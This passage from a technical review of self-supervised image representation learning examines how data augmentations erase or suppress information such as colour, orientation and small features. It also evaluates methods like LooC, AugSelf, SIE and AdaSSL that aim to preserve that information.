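| DeepCluster-v2 | 94.7% | 95.3% |
| Trained with labels | 89.9% | 95.5% |

The 13 self-supervised encoders' scores spanned 30 percentage points when the encoders were frozen, but only about 6 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can therefore make up for most of what a poor encoder lacks on this task, whether or not that is colour. When frozen, the best self-supervised encoders beat the supervised one despite their poorer colours.

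Embeddings usually keep some colour information, as the earlier tests of SimCLR's encoder and the Appearance encoder showed. Training with strong colour distortion probably removes some colour information and makes the rest harder to use.

### Orientation

Photographs of flowers look much the same from any angle, but cars rarely appear upside down. Zhang and Ma (2022), in *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning*, say that rotation therefore helps with flowers but harms most ImageNet categories, and that colour changes do the opposite.

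In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured how much information about orientation an encoder loses when rotation is one of its training augmentations. They trained MoCo on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with and without rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. Then they fitted one linear classifier to predict the object's class and another to predict which of four orientations the image was in.

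| Training | Which way up | Naming the object |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo, no rotation | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| MoCo, each view rotated independently | 43.3% | 79.4% |
| MoCo, both views rotated by the same angle | 45.5% | 78.1% |
| With labels | 72.3% | 83.7% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so adding rotation removed about half of the encoder's advantage over guessing. A linear classifier could still recover the rest. SimCLR's encoder also kept much of the information about rotation.

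Turning both views by the same angle recovered only about two points of accuracy (third row), which is surprising because nothing in the loss then requires the network to ignore the angle. Applying the same colour changes to both views likewise left most of DINOv2's invariance in place. One possible reason for the rotation result is that a network trained on objects shown equally often at every angle never learns which way up they normally stand.

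Flipping a written character can change its label, since a 2 flipped top to bottom looks much like a 5. In *No Free Lunch in Self Supervised Representation Learning*, Bendidi, Bardes and colleagues (2023) trained MoCo-v2 on handwritten digits with two sets of augmentations. A linear probe classified 99.6% of the digits correctly when the set was padding, colour inversion, rotation and cropping, but 62.1% when it was vertical flips, rotation, cropping and random erasing. The sets also differ in ways other than flips, so flips may not account for the whole drop.

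The second encoder's embeddings clustered by the thickness and flow of the strokes instead, which would be useful for telling writers apart. Agreement between the clusters and the digits fell from 0.83 to 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score for how well separated the clusters were, which needs no labels, fell only from 0.87 to 0.66, so someone without labels would have had little warning of the problem.

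Invariance to mirroring likewise erases the difference between left and right. A strictly mirror-invariant encoder could not tell a "b" from a "d", or a sign pointing left from one pointing right. Fine-tuning could teach the encoder the difference again, but only if the fine-tuning images are not also mirrored at random.

### Classes that lose while the average gains

An augmentation that suits most classes can still harm a few. Bendidi and colleagues varied the strength of common augmentations in self-supervised training and found that accuracy on individual classes changed considerably, even though the average hardly did. With VICReg, small crops made the encoder better at recognising caterpillars, probably because they emphasise texture, but worse at recognising crocodiles.

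They also counted how many classes had at least one "opposite", a class whose accuracy fell as the first class's accuracy rose. In CIFAR-100, a considerable share of classes had one when the hue distortion varied. This count could overstate the problem because each class has 99 possible opposites. If a test wrongly flags 2.5% of unrelated pairs, about 90% of classes would have an opposite by chance. The researchers also required a correlation below −0.3, which makes false alarms rarer if they used every training run separately, but not if they averaged the runs first.

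The largest reported losses come from networks trained with labels. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with increasingly severe crops and averaged the results over 20 runs. Average accuracy across classes rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. The harm can carry over to a later task. They froze the encoders and fitted linear classifiers to iNaturalist, and accuracy on one of its 10,000 classes fell from 70% to 30%.

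Few classes lose this much accuracy. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, compared five runs using random crops with five using a fixed central crop. In an average pairing of a random-crop run with a fixed-crop run, random crops lowered accuracy on 12.3% of the classes, but only 17 of the thousand classes lost accuracy in more than 70% of the pairings. "Cassette player" lost 22 percentage points and "barn spider" 7.7.

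Erased information can't fully explain why augmentations help some classes and hurt others. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun found that weight decay, which penalizes large weights and doesn't alter the images, also helps some classes and hurts others. Their statistical test at 99% confidence flagged 2.6% of classes as not benefiting from random crops in a ResNet-50, and 15.3% as not benefiting from weight decay.

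*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) found that much of the apparent harm comes from ImageNet's labels. Each photograph has one official label, even if two would be right. The researchers rescored the networks with corrected labels that allow several answers. For the 50 classes that strong crops hurt most, the average loss shrank from 5% to 1%. The loss on "barn spider" disappeared, and strong crops gave the best result for that class. The number of classes that lost more than 4% fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11%.

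They then examined which classes the networks confused when crops were strong:

- 53% of the confusions were between similar things, such as a frying pan and a wok.
- 21% were between things that appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard.
- 16% were between classes with nearly the same meaning, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".
- 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

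In the third group, the network has lost nothing that fine-tuning could restore, because the two labels describe the same objects. The other confusions can be real mistakes. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, and training then labels that picture "car". The network later classifies photographs of wheels as cars. The augmentation graph contains the same kind of misleading link, so crops can also make these classes harder to distinguish in self-supervised training.

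If this account is right, cropping cars less severely should protect "wheel". Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by weakening the crops for the 50 classes with the largest increase in false positives. Accuracy on the 50 most harmed classes rose from 53.9% to 56.3%, and average accuracy across all classes fell by only 0.1 points. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun had instead removed augmentation from the harmed classes themselves. When Kirichenko and colleagues repeated this, accuracy on those classes fell to 43.0%.

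This is good evidence that the harm comes from overlap between classes. But the researchers retrained the whole network each time, so the result doesn't show whether the original embedding had lost the difference between cars and wheels or the classifier's boundary was in the wrong place.

### When an easy feature crowds out a hard one

Embeddings represent colour and orientation poorly because the augmentations change them. Another failure, called feature suppression, affects properties that the augmentations don't change. If both views share an easy property that is enough to match them, the network may never learn the harder properties they also share. SimCLR's colour shortcut is one example. Another comes from Tian and colleagues, whose embedding lost the moving digits when both views shared a background.

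In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) added handwritten digits to ImageNet photographs so that they could control how strongly the digits competed with the photographed objects. They gave each photograph one digit, copied it to nine places, and then applied SimCLR's usual augmentations. As they increased the number of distinct digits, a linear probe got better at classifying digits and much worse at classifying objects. The digits made little difference for a network trained with ImageNet labels.

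In a second experiment, each image contained two digits on an otherwise empty canvas. One was always 20 pixels across, and the researchers enlarged the other. The table gives linear-probe accuracy for the small digit.

| Size of the other digit | Trained with labels | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.1% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 16.5% |
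| 50 pixels | 99.2% | 87.5% | 96.5% | 16.6% |
| 60 pixels | 99.1% | 24.9% | 88.5% | 16.6% |
| 80 pixels | 99.0% | 20.3% | 39.9% | 16.5% |

At a temperature of 0.2, SimCLR's accuracy on the small digit fell from almost perfect to hardly better than an untrained network's, while its accuracy on the large digit stayed at about 99%. A lower temperature delayed the drop but didn't prevent it.

The comparison with the untrained network also shows that a low score doesn't prove erasure. Random weights need not destroy the digit, yet a linear probe can barely recover it from their output. The small digit may likewise still be in SimCLR's embedding. Fine-tuning would probably restore it, since the same architecture learned both digits when it had labels, but this experiment tested only frozen encoders.

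In a third experiment, Chen, Luo and Li attached a random number to each image as extra channels, which the augmentations did not alter. Fewer than 15 bits of this shared information were enough to make networks trained on CIFAR-10 ignore the picture entirely. A 15-bit number has 32,768 possible values, so in a batch of 1,024 photographs, the chance that any other photograph shares a given one's number is only about 3%. The number alone therefore almost always identifies the right partner, and the network gains very little from using the picture as well.

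Larger batches would make such coincidences more common, but the batch has to double for each bit added to the random number. Chen, Luo and Li estimate that 30 bits would require more than a billion images per batch. BYOL, which has no negatives, also failed in a preliminary test. A variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input, suffered much less. This makes sense because it cannot reconstruct the picture from the random number.

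*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proves that an encoder can minimise the contrastive loss while suppressing features that the augmentations leave unchanged. Suppose every image has a colour, a shape and a texture, all independent, and the augmentations change none of them. If the colours are evenly spread, an encoder that outputs only the colour minimises the loss, because it gives both views of an image the same output and spreads the outputs evenly. An encoder that outputs only the shape does equally well. The proof assumes unlimited negatives and an output with the same number of dimensions as a single feature. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees that all content survives, avoids this problem by assuming one output dimension for each content variable.

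An encoder with a lower loss can produce a worse embedding. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on artificial images with ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Encoders with a lower loss were better at recognising colour but worse at recognising shape and texture. Among seven encoders trained on photographs with digits pasted over them, those with a lower loss were better at recognising the digits but worse at recognising the objects.

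Changing the difficulty of the matching task changed which feature the encoder learned. At high temperatures, linear probes could read colour well but shape and texture badly. At low temperatures, which put more weight on the most similar negatives, this reversed. The researchers explain the reversal with a second theorem. If the positive pair and all the negatives have the same colour, colour can't help match the views, and every encoder that minimises the loss ignores it. Putting more weight on negatives that are similar in the features the network already uses therefore forces it to learn new features, but at the expense of the old ones.

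*Learning the Unlearned* (2024) repeated these tests with SimCLR and MoCo-v2 and again found suppression, but this time both methods learned texture as well as colour and did poorly only on shape. The paper also reports severe suppression in CLIP, so matching images with captions instead of augmented views doesn't remove the problem.

### When the nuisance is the measurement

Image properties that matter little in ordinary photographs can be essential data in scientific images. The brightness of a point in a CT scan records how strongly the tissue there absorbs X-rays, so changing the brightness can make one tissue look like another. Resizing a crop changes the apparent size of a tumour or a cell.

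Bendidi and colleagues trained MoCo-v2 on microscopy images, each centred on a cell. Some cells were untreated and others had been treated with one of three drugs. They used two sets of augmentations for training. Both included colour changes and affine transformations, but one added slight random crops and the other strong rotations. They then divided the embeddings into two clusters and measured how well the clusters matched treatment, on the same scale from chance to perfect agreement.

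| Drug | With crops | With rotations | Pretrained ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nocodazole | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Cytochalasin B | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Taxol | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

A cell on a slide has no natural orientation, so rotating the image doesn't change what it shows about the cell's condition. But a crop can cut off the edge of the cell, where some of the drug's effects are visible. Rotating but not cropping was therefore the better choice here, the opposite of the usual advice for photographs. In another run with random crops, the embeddings grouped the images by the number and size of the cells instead of their shape.

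Clustering is a stricter test than a linear probe because it doesn't use labels to find the relevant directions. Weak clusters show that treatment was not among the main differences between embeddings, but the embeddings may still have contained information about it, and fine-tuning might well have recovered it.

The evidence for radiology is less direct. Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales tested their ImageNet encoders using 20 labelled examples of each of five classes. On chest X-rays, the best encoder reached 31.5% accuracy, against 20% for guessing. On skin lesions, MoCo-v1 reached 53.8% and SwAV 47.1%, although SwAV is almost 15 points better on ImageNet. A ranking on everyday photographs therefore seems to be a poor guide to performance on medical images. But none of these encoders had trained on medical images, so we can't separate the effect of the augmentations from the effect of unfamiliar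 images.

Two methods from 2026, HERO for tissue images and Patil and Wang's for microscope images, treat colour or noise more carefully than the usual augmentations do.

### Would the label survive?

Before training, a practitioner can check whether the augmentations preserve what the task needs:

1. Take about 50 images from each class and alter them exactly as training would.
2. Show each view on its own to someone who knows the task, and ask for the label.
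3. For each class, count the correct answers and note which other classes the wrong answers name.

Unaltered images should go through the same procedure, since experts also disagree about those. With 50 views per class, a score of 80% has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, so the check can detect only large problems. If experts are scarce, a trained classifier can replace them. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun tested six pretrained networks on altered images this way and found that accuracy dropped at very different strengths of alteration depending on the class.

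They also proved a theorem that supports the check for training with labels. If an augmentation changes the true answer for an image and the network still fits its training labels perfectly, the network must be wrong about the altered image. Which classes experts confuse matters as much as their scores. If experts mistake cropped cars for wheels, the crops may harm performance on the "wheel" class, even though every view of a wheel is easy to name.

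An augmentation that fails the check may do harm, but it can still be worth using. *Feature Dropout* (2022) points out that common augmentations often fail. Hue shifts can change a bird's apparent species, and a severe brightness change can turn any photograph black. Contrastive methods use such changes anyway, and colour distortion helped with flowers at full resolution. It is sensible to train a second encoder with a milder version of the augmentation and compare the two encoders class by class, as Kirichenko and colleagues recommend for supervised networks.

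A feature can pass the check and still be suppressed. When a digit is pasted on a photograph, both the digit and the object behind it survive cropping and recolouring, yet SimCLR learned mainly the digit. So it is also worth looking for other features that survive and could identify an image, such as a hospital's stamp on an X-ray or the pattern of dust on a lens.

If the trained encoder still does badly, training a small nonlinear classifier on the frozen embedding can help show why. If this classifier succeeds where a linear probe fails, the embedding contains the information and the user needs only a better classifier. If it also fails but fine-tuning works, the encoder probably dropped the property or encoded it in a form too complex for the classifier to use, and each new task will need enough labels for the encoder to relearn it.

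## Can an embedding keep the erased information?

Several methods train an encoder to match augmented views while keeping more of the information that the augmentations change. Each adds a loss term that rewards the network for recording the change. In small experiments, the resulting embeddings hold more information about colour, position or rotation and usually do better on tasks that need it. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the kept information. The papers that introduced the main methods also did not test them on models as large as DINOv3.

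Unlike joining the embeddings of separately trained encoders, the methods in this section need only one encoder.

### One output for each augmentation

Xiao and colleagues measured how much orientation information MoCo loses when its training images are rotated, and proposed leave-one-out contrastive learning (LooC) as a remedy. In LooC, one encoder feeds several projectors, called heads. The first head is trained to be invariant to every augmentation, and each of the others to all but one.

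LooC makes four views of each photograph when the augmentations are colour changes and rotation. Suppose the first view of a flower is pink and upside down. The second has a random colour and angle, the third is pink at a new angle, and the fourth is upside down in a new colour. The colour head has to match the first view with the third and treat the second and fourth as negatives, although they show the same flower. It can do this only if the encoder records the colour.

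For n augmentations, the loss is the average over all the heads:

L = (ℓ₀ + ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ) / (n + 1)

Here ℓ₀ is the usual InfoNCE loss, and each other ℓᵢ is an InfoNCE loss with the partner and extra negatives chosen for that head.

The rotation head restored the information about orientation. A linear probe on LooC's encoder identified an image's orientation correctly 65.2% of the time, compared with 61.1% for MoCo trained without rotation. LooC's object classification accuracy was 80.2%, slightly below the same MoCo model's 81.0%.

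The gains on other tasks are harder to interpret. On iNaturalist, MoCo with colour changes reached 36.2% accuracy and LooC with colour changes and rotation reached 44.0%, but the two encoders trained on different augmentations. A fairer comparison trains every encoder with colour changes, rotation and random textures, and includes a version of MoCo with several heads that all have the same task.

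| Encoder | 100-class ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| LooC, shared encoder | 78.5% | 41.7% |
| MoCo with extra heads, outputs joined | 80.8% | 43.4% |
| LooC, outputs of all heads joined | 82.2% | 45.9% |

Joining LooC's heads gained 6.4 percentage points over MoCo on iNaturalist, but adding extra heads that weren't separated by augmentation gained 3.9. About 60% of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on giving each augmentation its own head. Xiao and colleagues expect that MoCo with extra heads would still do badly at identifying orientations, but they didn't test this.

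Keeping information can also make a classifier less robust. On corrupted photographs, a classifier that used only the fully invariant head reached 48.0% accuracy. Adding the texture head lowered this to 44.1%, probably because the classifier relied on textures that the corruption had damaged. Adding the rotation head instead raised it to 52.6%.

LooC needs an extra view for every augmentation, and the joined version also needs a separate copy of the network's last block for each head. LooC works only with contrastive losses because it needs negatives. *Seasonal Contrast* (2021) uses the same design for satellite images, with separate heads that make the encoder keep both what changes over time and what stays the same. According to the paper *InfoNCE* (2024), Zhang and Ma's related method applies the loss at several depths of the encoder and includes the augmentation settings in the projector's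 input.

### Separating content from style

In LooC, the colour head may record the flower's shape as well as its colour, since both help to find the right partner. Eastwood, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations*, try to make each head record only one kind of information. They use one content head, which has to ignore all M groups of augmentations, and M style heads, which each ignore all but one. Their loss has the form

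L = Σₘ λₘDₘ − H(z₀, z₁, …, z_M) − H(z₀)

where Dₘ is the difference between the two views' outputs in head m, λₘ is a weight, z₀ is the content output, and H measures how widely the outputs spread. The first H covers all the heads together. If the colour head repeats the flower's shape, it adds nothing to the joint spread, so the loss favours using that head for colour alone. The second H keeps the shape in the content head.

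The researchers prove that the best solution recovers the content and each style variable separately. The proof assumes that each style head outputs a single number and that content and style are independent after augmentation. If tulips are usually red and augmentation only shifts their existing hue, the colour still depends on the species and the theorem doesn't apply. The researchers call this kind of dependence arguably the most realistic case and think it makes recovering the style variables infeasible.

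The researchers trained SimCLR and VICReg on ImageNet with two style heads, one for crops and flips and one for changes in colour and blur. On 13 downstream tasks, the projected embeddings did better than those from ordinary training. But applying the new loss to an already trained model barely improved the encoder's own embeddings, which are the ones people normally use. Training SimCLR with the new loss from the start made them worse, and VICReg was too unstable to train that way.

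Even after the improvement, the projected embeddings were about 20 percentage points worse than the encoder's. The projector already lets the encoder avoid much of the invariance, so a method can restore a lot of information to the projector's output without helping the encoder.

### Predicting the difference between views

Lee and colleagues give the network an additional task, called AugSelf, of working out how the augmentations of two views differ. If the program set the brightness of one view to 0.8 and the other to 0.3, the correct answer is 0.5. A small network φ receives the encoder's embeddings of both views and predicts such differences for the colour settings and for the position and size of the crop. The total loss is

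L = L_match + λ Σₐ ‖φₐ(f(v₁), f(v₂)) − (ω₁ᵃ − ω₂ᵃ)‖²

where L_match is the ordinary loss, v₁ and v₂ are the views, and ω₁ᵃ and ω₂ᵃ are their settings for augmentation a. The matching loss still acts on the projector's output, so the encoder can keep the colour for φ while the projector removes it.

The table gives linear-probe accuracy with SimSiam. The first two rows use a small network trained on STL-10, and the last two use a larger network trained on 100 ImageNet classes.

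| Training | Flowers | Food | CIFAR-10 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 59.2% | 34.0% | 82.4% | 16.9% |
| STL-10, with AugSelf | 72.2% | 41.6% | 82.8% | 21.2% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 88.1% | 61.5% | 86.9% | 48.2% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes, with AugSelf | 90.7% | 65.6% | 88.8% | 47.5% |

AugSelf improved SimSiam and MoCo-v2 in 20 of 22 tests. It also made information about colour much easier to read out. Lee and colleagues rearranged the red, green and blue channels of photographs and trained a linear classifier to identify which of the six possible orders each photograph had. Accuracy rose from 24.7% without AugSelf to 60.5% with it, although neither encoder had seen rearranged channels in training. Guessing would give 16.7%.

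Measured invariance barely changed. The average cosine similarity between original and altered photographs went from 0.926 to 0.925 for SimSiam and from 0.956 to 0.945 for BYOL, and rose very slightly for SimCLR and MoCo-v2. Lee and colleagues conclude that a network can learn to record the augmentations with little loss of invariance. But they measured the projector's output, which the matching loss acts on directly, so the encoder itself may still have become less invariant.

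The method adds little computation and needs no extra views. Its main limitation is that it requires describing each augmentation with numbers, which is difficult for alterations made by a generative model. It also doesn't fully protect the encoder from an unhelpful augmentation. Adding rotation lowered accuracy on STL-10 from 85.2% to 80.1% with SimSiam alone, and from 85.7% to 82.7% when AugSelf also predicted the rotation.

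### Predicting the altered embedding

Dangovski and colleagues' equivariant contrastive learning (2021) also adds a task in which the network predicts rotations. Garrido, Najman and LeCun (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Split Invariant Equivariant Representations*, argue that such tasks don't guarantee equivariance. A network may be able to tell how far an object has turned even if no simple rule gives the object's new embedding from the old one.

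Their method, SIE, trains such a rule directly. It splits an embedding of 512 numbers into two halves, each with its own projector. The first half should stay the same when an object turns, and the second should change predictably. Apart from VICReg's terms against collapse, the loss is

L = λ₁ ‖z_inv − z′_inv‖² + λ₂ ‖P(g) z_equi − z′_equi‖²

where z and z′ are the projected embeddings of the two views, g is the rotation between them, and P(g) is a matrix that a small network computes from g.

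Earlier methods gave the predictor the embedding and the rotation side by side, so training could set the weights on the rotation to zero and produce an ordinary invariant encoder. In SIE, every entry of P(g) is a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the rotation, with no constant added, so the predictor cannot ignore the rotation.

Garrido and colleagues tested the methods on about 2.5 million computer-generated images of 52,472 objects in 55 classes. They trained a linear classifier to identify the object and a small network to predict the rotation between two views from the views' embeddings.

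| Training | Naming the object | Rotation (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 84.7% | 0.41 |
| VICReg, both views in the same pose | 72.8% | 0.56 |
| SIE | 82.9% | 0.73 |
| SimCLR | 86.7% | 0.50 |
| SimCLR with AugSelf | 85.1% | 0.75 |
| EquiMod, an earlier equivariant method | 87.2% | 0.47 |
| EquiMod with SIE's kind of predictor | 87.2% | 0.60 |
| With labels for each task | 87.5% | 0.76 |

EquiMod with its original predictor kept no more information about rotation than SimCLR did, which fits the explanation that the predictor did not use the rotation. SIE kept much more than VICReg, but its object classification accuracy was 1.8 percentage points lower. AugSelf did slightly better than SIE on both measures, though its training task was the same as the rotation test.

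SIE's advantage is that its rule can predict how an embedding will change. The researchers used the rule to predict an object's embedding in a new pose, then found the closest match among the 50 images of that object. The match was correct 30% of the time, compared with 5% for EquiMod with the new predictor and 2% for guessing.

The split was only partly successful, because the equivariant half also encoded the object's identity. A classifier using that half alone identified 80.3% of objects correctly. SIE also kept only the information its loss trained it to keep. A linear regression predicted the colours of the floor and light with an R² of only 0.07, about the same as for VICReg.

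### Inferring an unknown change

SIE needs to know the exact rotation between two views. Seq-JEPA, which Ghaemi and colleagues presented in 2024, likewise gives its predictor the settings of the augmentation. Such settings don't exist for two photographs of the same person or two parts of a video. Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance*, therefore have the model infer what changed. In their method, AdaSSL, a small network looks at the embeddings of both views and produces a list of numbers r. A predictor then uses r and the first embedding to predict the second. The loss is

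L = L_match((x, r), x⁺) + βR(r)

where x and x⁺ are the two views and R is a penalty on the information in r. One version of AdaSSL penalises r for containing information that the model could not have guessed from the first view. The other penalises the number of entries in r that are not zero.

Without the penalty, r could simply copy the second embedding. The researchers explain the danger with an identity for mutual information:

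I(f(x); f(x⁺)) = I(f(x), r; f(x⁺)) − I(r; f(x⁺) | f(x))

Suppose a video shows one of 512 equally common models of car, which then turns left or right with equal probability. An encoder that records the model and the turn stores 10 bits about the later part of the video. Given the earlier part, r needs to supply only the turn, so the right-hand side is 10 − 1 = 9 bits. Now suppose another encoder records only a random 10-bit tint, chosen separately for each part. If r copies the second tint, the prediction is again perfect, but the right-hand side is 10 − 10 = 0 bits. Both encoders store 10 bits and allow perfect prediction, so only the penalty on r distinguishes the useful encoder from the useless one.

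Ordinary augmentations make this shortcut more likely because they add differences that r can record. Zhang and colleagues often infer r from a third view, which has the same content as the second but different random alterations. From the third view, r can record that the car turned left but not how the second view was tinted. On photographs of celebrities, leaving out the third view lowered the encoder's score at recognising facial attributes from 0.601 to 0.587, on a scale from 0 to 1.

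One experiment tested the penalty on videos of moving digits that randomly change speed and direction. It compared AdaSSL with BYOL, using linear models to recover the digit and its velocity.

| Training | Digit, from the encoder | Velocity (R²), from the encoder | Velocity (R²), from the projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 90.4% | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| BYOL, given the true change in velocity | 93.1% | 0.88 | 0.00 |
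| AdaSSL without the penalty | 94.2% | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| AdaSSL | 93.8% | 0.92 | 0.87 |

The penalty changed the projected embedding a lot but the encoder's embedding only a little. BYOL's encoder had already kept most of the information about velocity, so here too the projector had prevented the encoder from losing it. Giving BYOL the true change in velocity did not make the projected embedding encode velocity at all, much as EquiMod's original predictor did not benefit from being given the rotation.

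Much of the improvement in other tests came from using natural pairs. On images of a teapot with ten varying properties, ordinary InfoNCE training with augmented pairs recovered those properties with an average R² of 0.34. Pairs that differed in a few of the properties raised this to 0.82, and the best version of AdaSSL raised it to 0.93. On the celebrity photographs, AdaSSL with natural pairs scored 0.601, hardly better than the 0.597 from ordinary training with strong augmentations. The version that limits the number of non-zero entries lowered BYOL's score on natural pairs from 0.561 to 0.533.

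### Kept information or a better training task?

A remedy might help a downstream task either by preserving a property the task needs, such as petal colour, or by teaching the encoder better features in general through its extra training task.

Lee and colleagues' results support both explanations. AugSelf clearly made colour easier to recover, and its largest gain was on flowers. But predicting colour changes is also a useful training task without a matching loss. An encoder trained this way reached 54.4% on Flowers, compared with 26.1% for random weights and 59.2% for SimSiam. AugSelf also improved results after fine-tuning, from 67.6% to 70.2% on bird species and from 66.7% to 70.2% on Food. Since fine-tuning can restore lost colours, these gains suggest that the features were better in other ways, though there may have been too little labelled data to restore everything.

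Garrido and colleagues' experiment shows that removing the pressure to erase a property isn't enough to make an encoder record it well. When both views showed an object in the same pose, VICReg's training didn't reward discarding rotation, yet the R² for predicting rotation from its embeddings was only 0.56. SIE and AugSelf reached 0.73 and 0.75 because they trained the encoder to represent rotation. For this property, it is hard to separate the effect of keeping the information from the effect of adding a training signal.

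To separate the two explanations for colour, one could repeat the Flowers test with grey photographs, both for fitting the probe and for testing it. AugSelf's advantage should disappear if it comes only from preserving colour, but much of it should remain if AugSelf teaches better features in general. Another control would be to add a task of similar difficulty that reveals nothing about the augmentations. Xiao and colleagues' extra heads come closest to this, and they produced more than half of the gain.

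### Larger models and datasets

The evidence comes from training runs that are small by current standards. Xiao and colleagues and Lee and colleagues trained on at most about 127,000 images. Among the other three papers, Garrido and colleagues used the largest dataset, 2.5 million computer-generated images. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on far larger collections.

The remedies may matter less at that scale. DINOv3 kept information about an object's rotation through its last layer without any of them, and colour distortion stopped harming flower recognition once Zini and colleagues used a larger network and sharper photographs. AugSelf's gain on Flowers with SimSiam also shrank from 13.0 percentage points to 2.6 when Lee and colleagues moved from STL-10 to ImageNet photographs. But the larger encoder made far fewer errors even without AugSelf, and the share of errors that AugSelf removed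 fell less sharply, from 32% to 22%. With MoCo-v2, that share rose slightly, from 15% to 19%. These comparisons change the network, the photographs and the length of training together, so they are weak evidence about scale.

The largest test of AdaSSL used a ResNet-50 and a million photographs of plants and animals, paired by species. AdaSSL did slightly better than InfoNCE when all the pairs were correct, and its advantage was clearer when more than half of the pairs contained different species from the same broad group. Zhang and colleagues leave vision transformers and uncurated web data for future work.

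A convincing test would be to train a large vision transformer on hundreds of millions of images, with and without one of these losses, and compare the encoder's embeddings. Gains in the projected embedding would not be enough, because Eastwood and colleagues found large gains there that did not carry over to the encoder.
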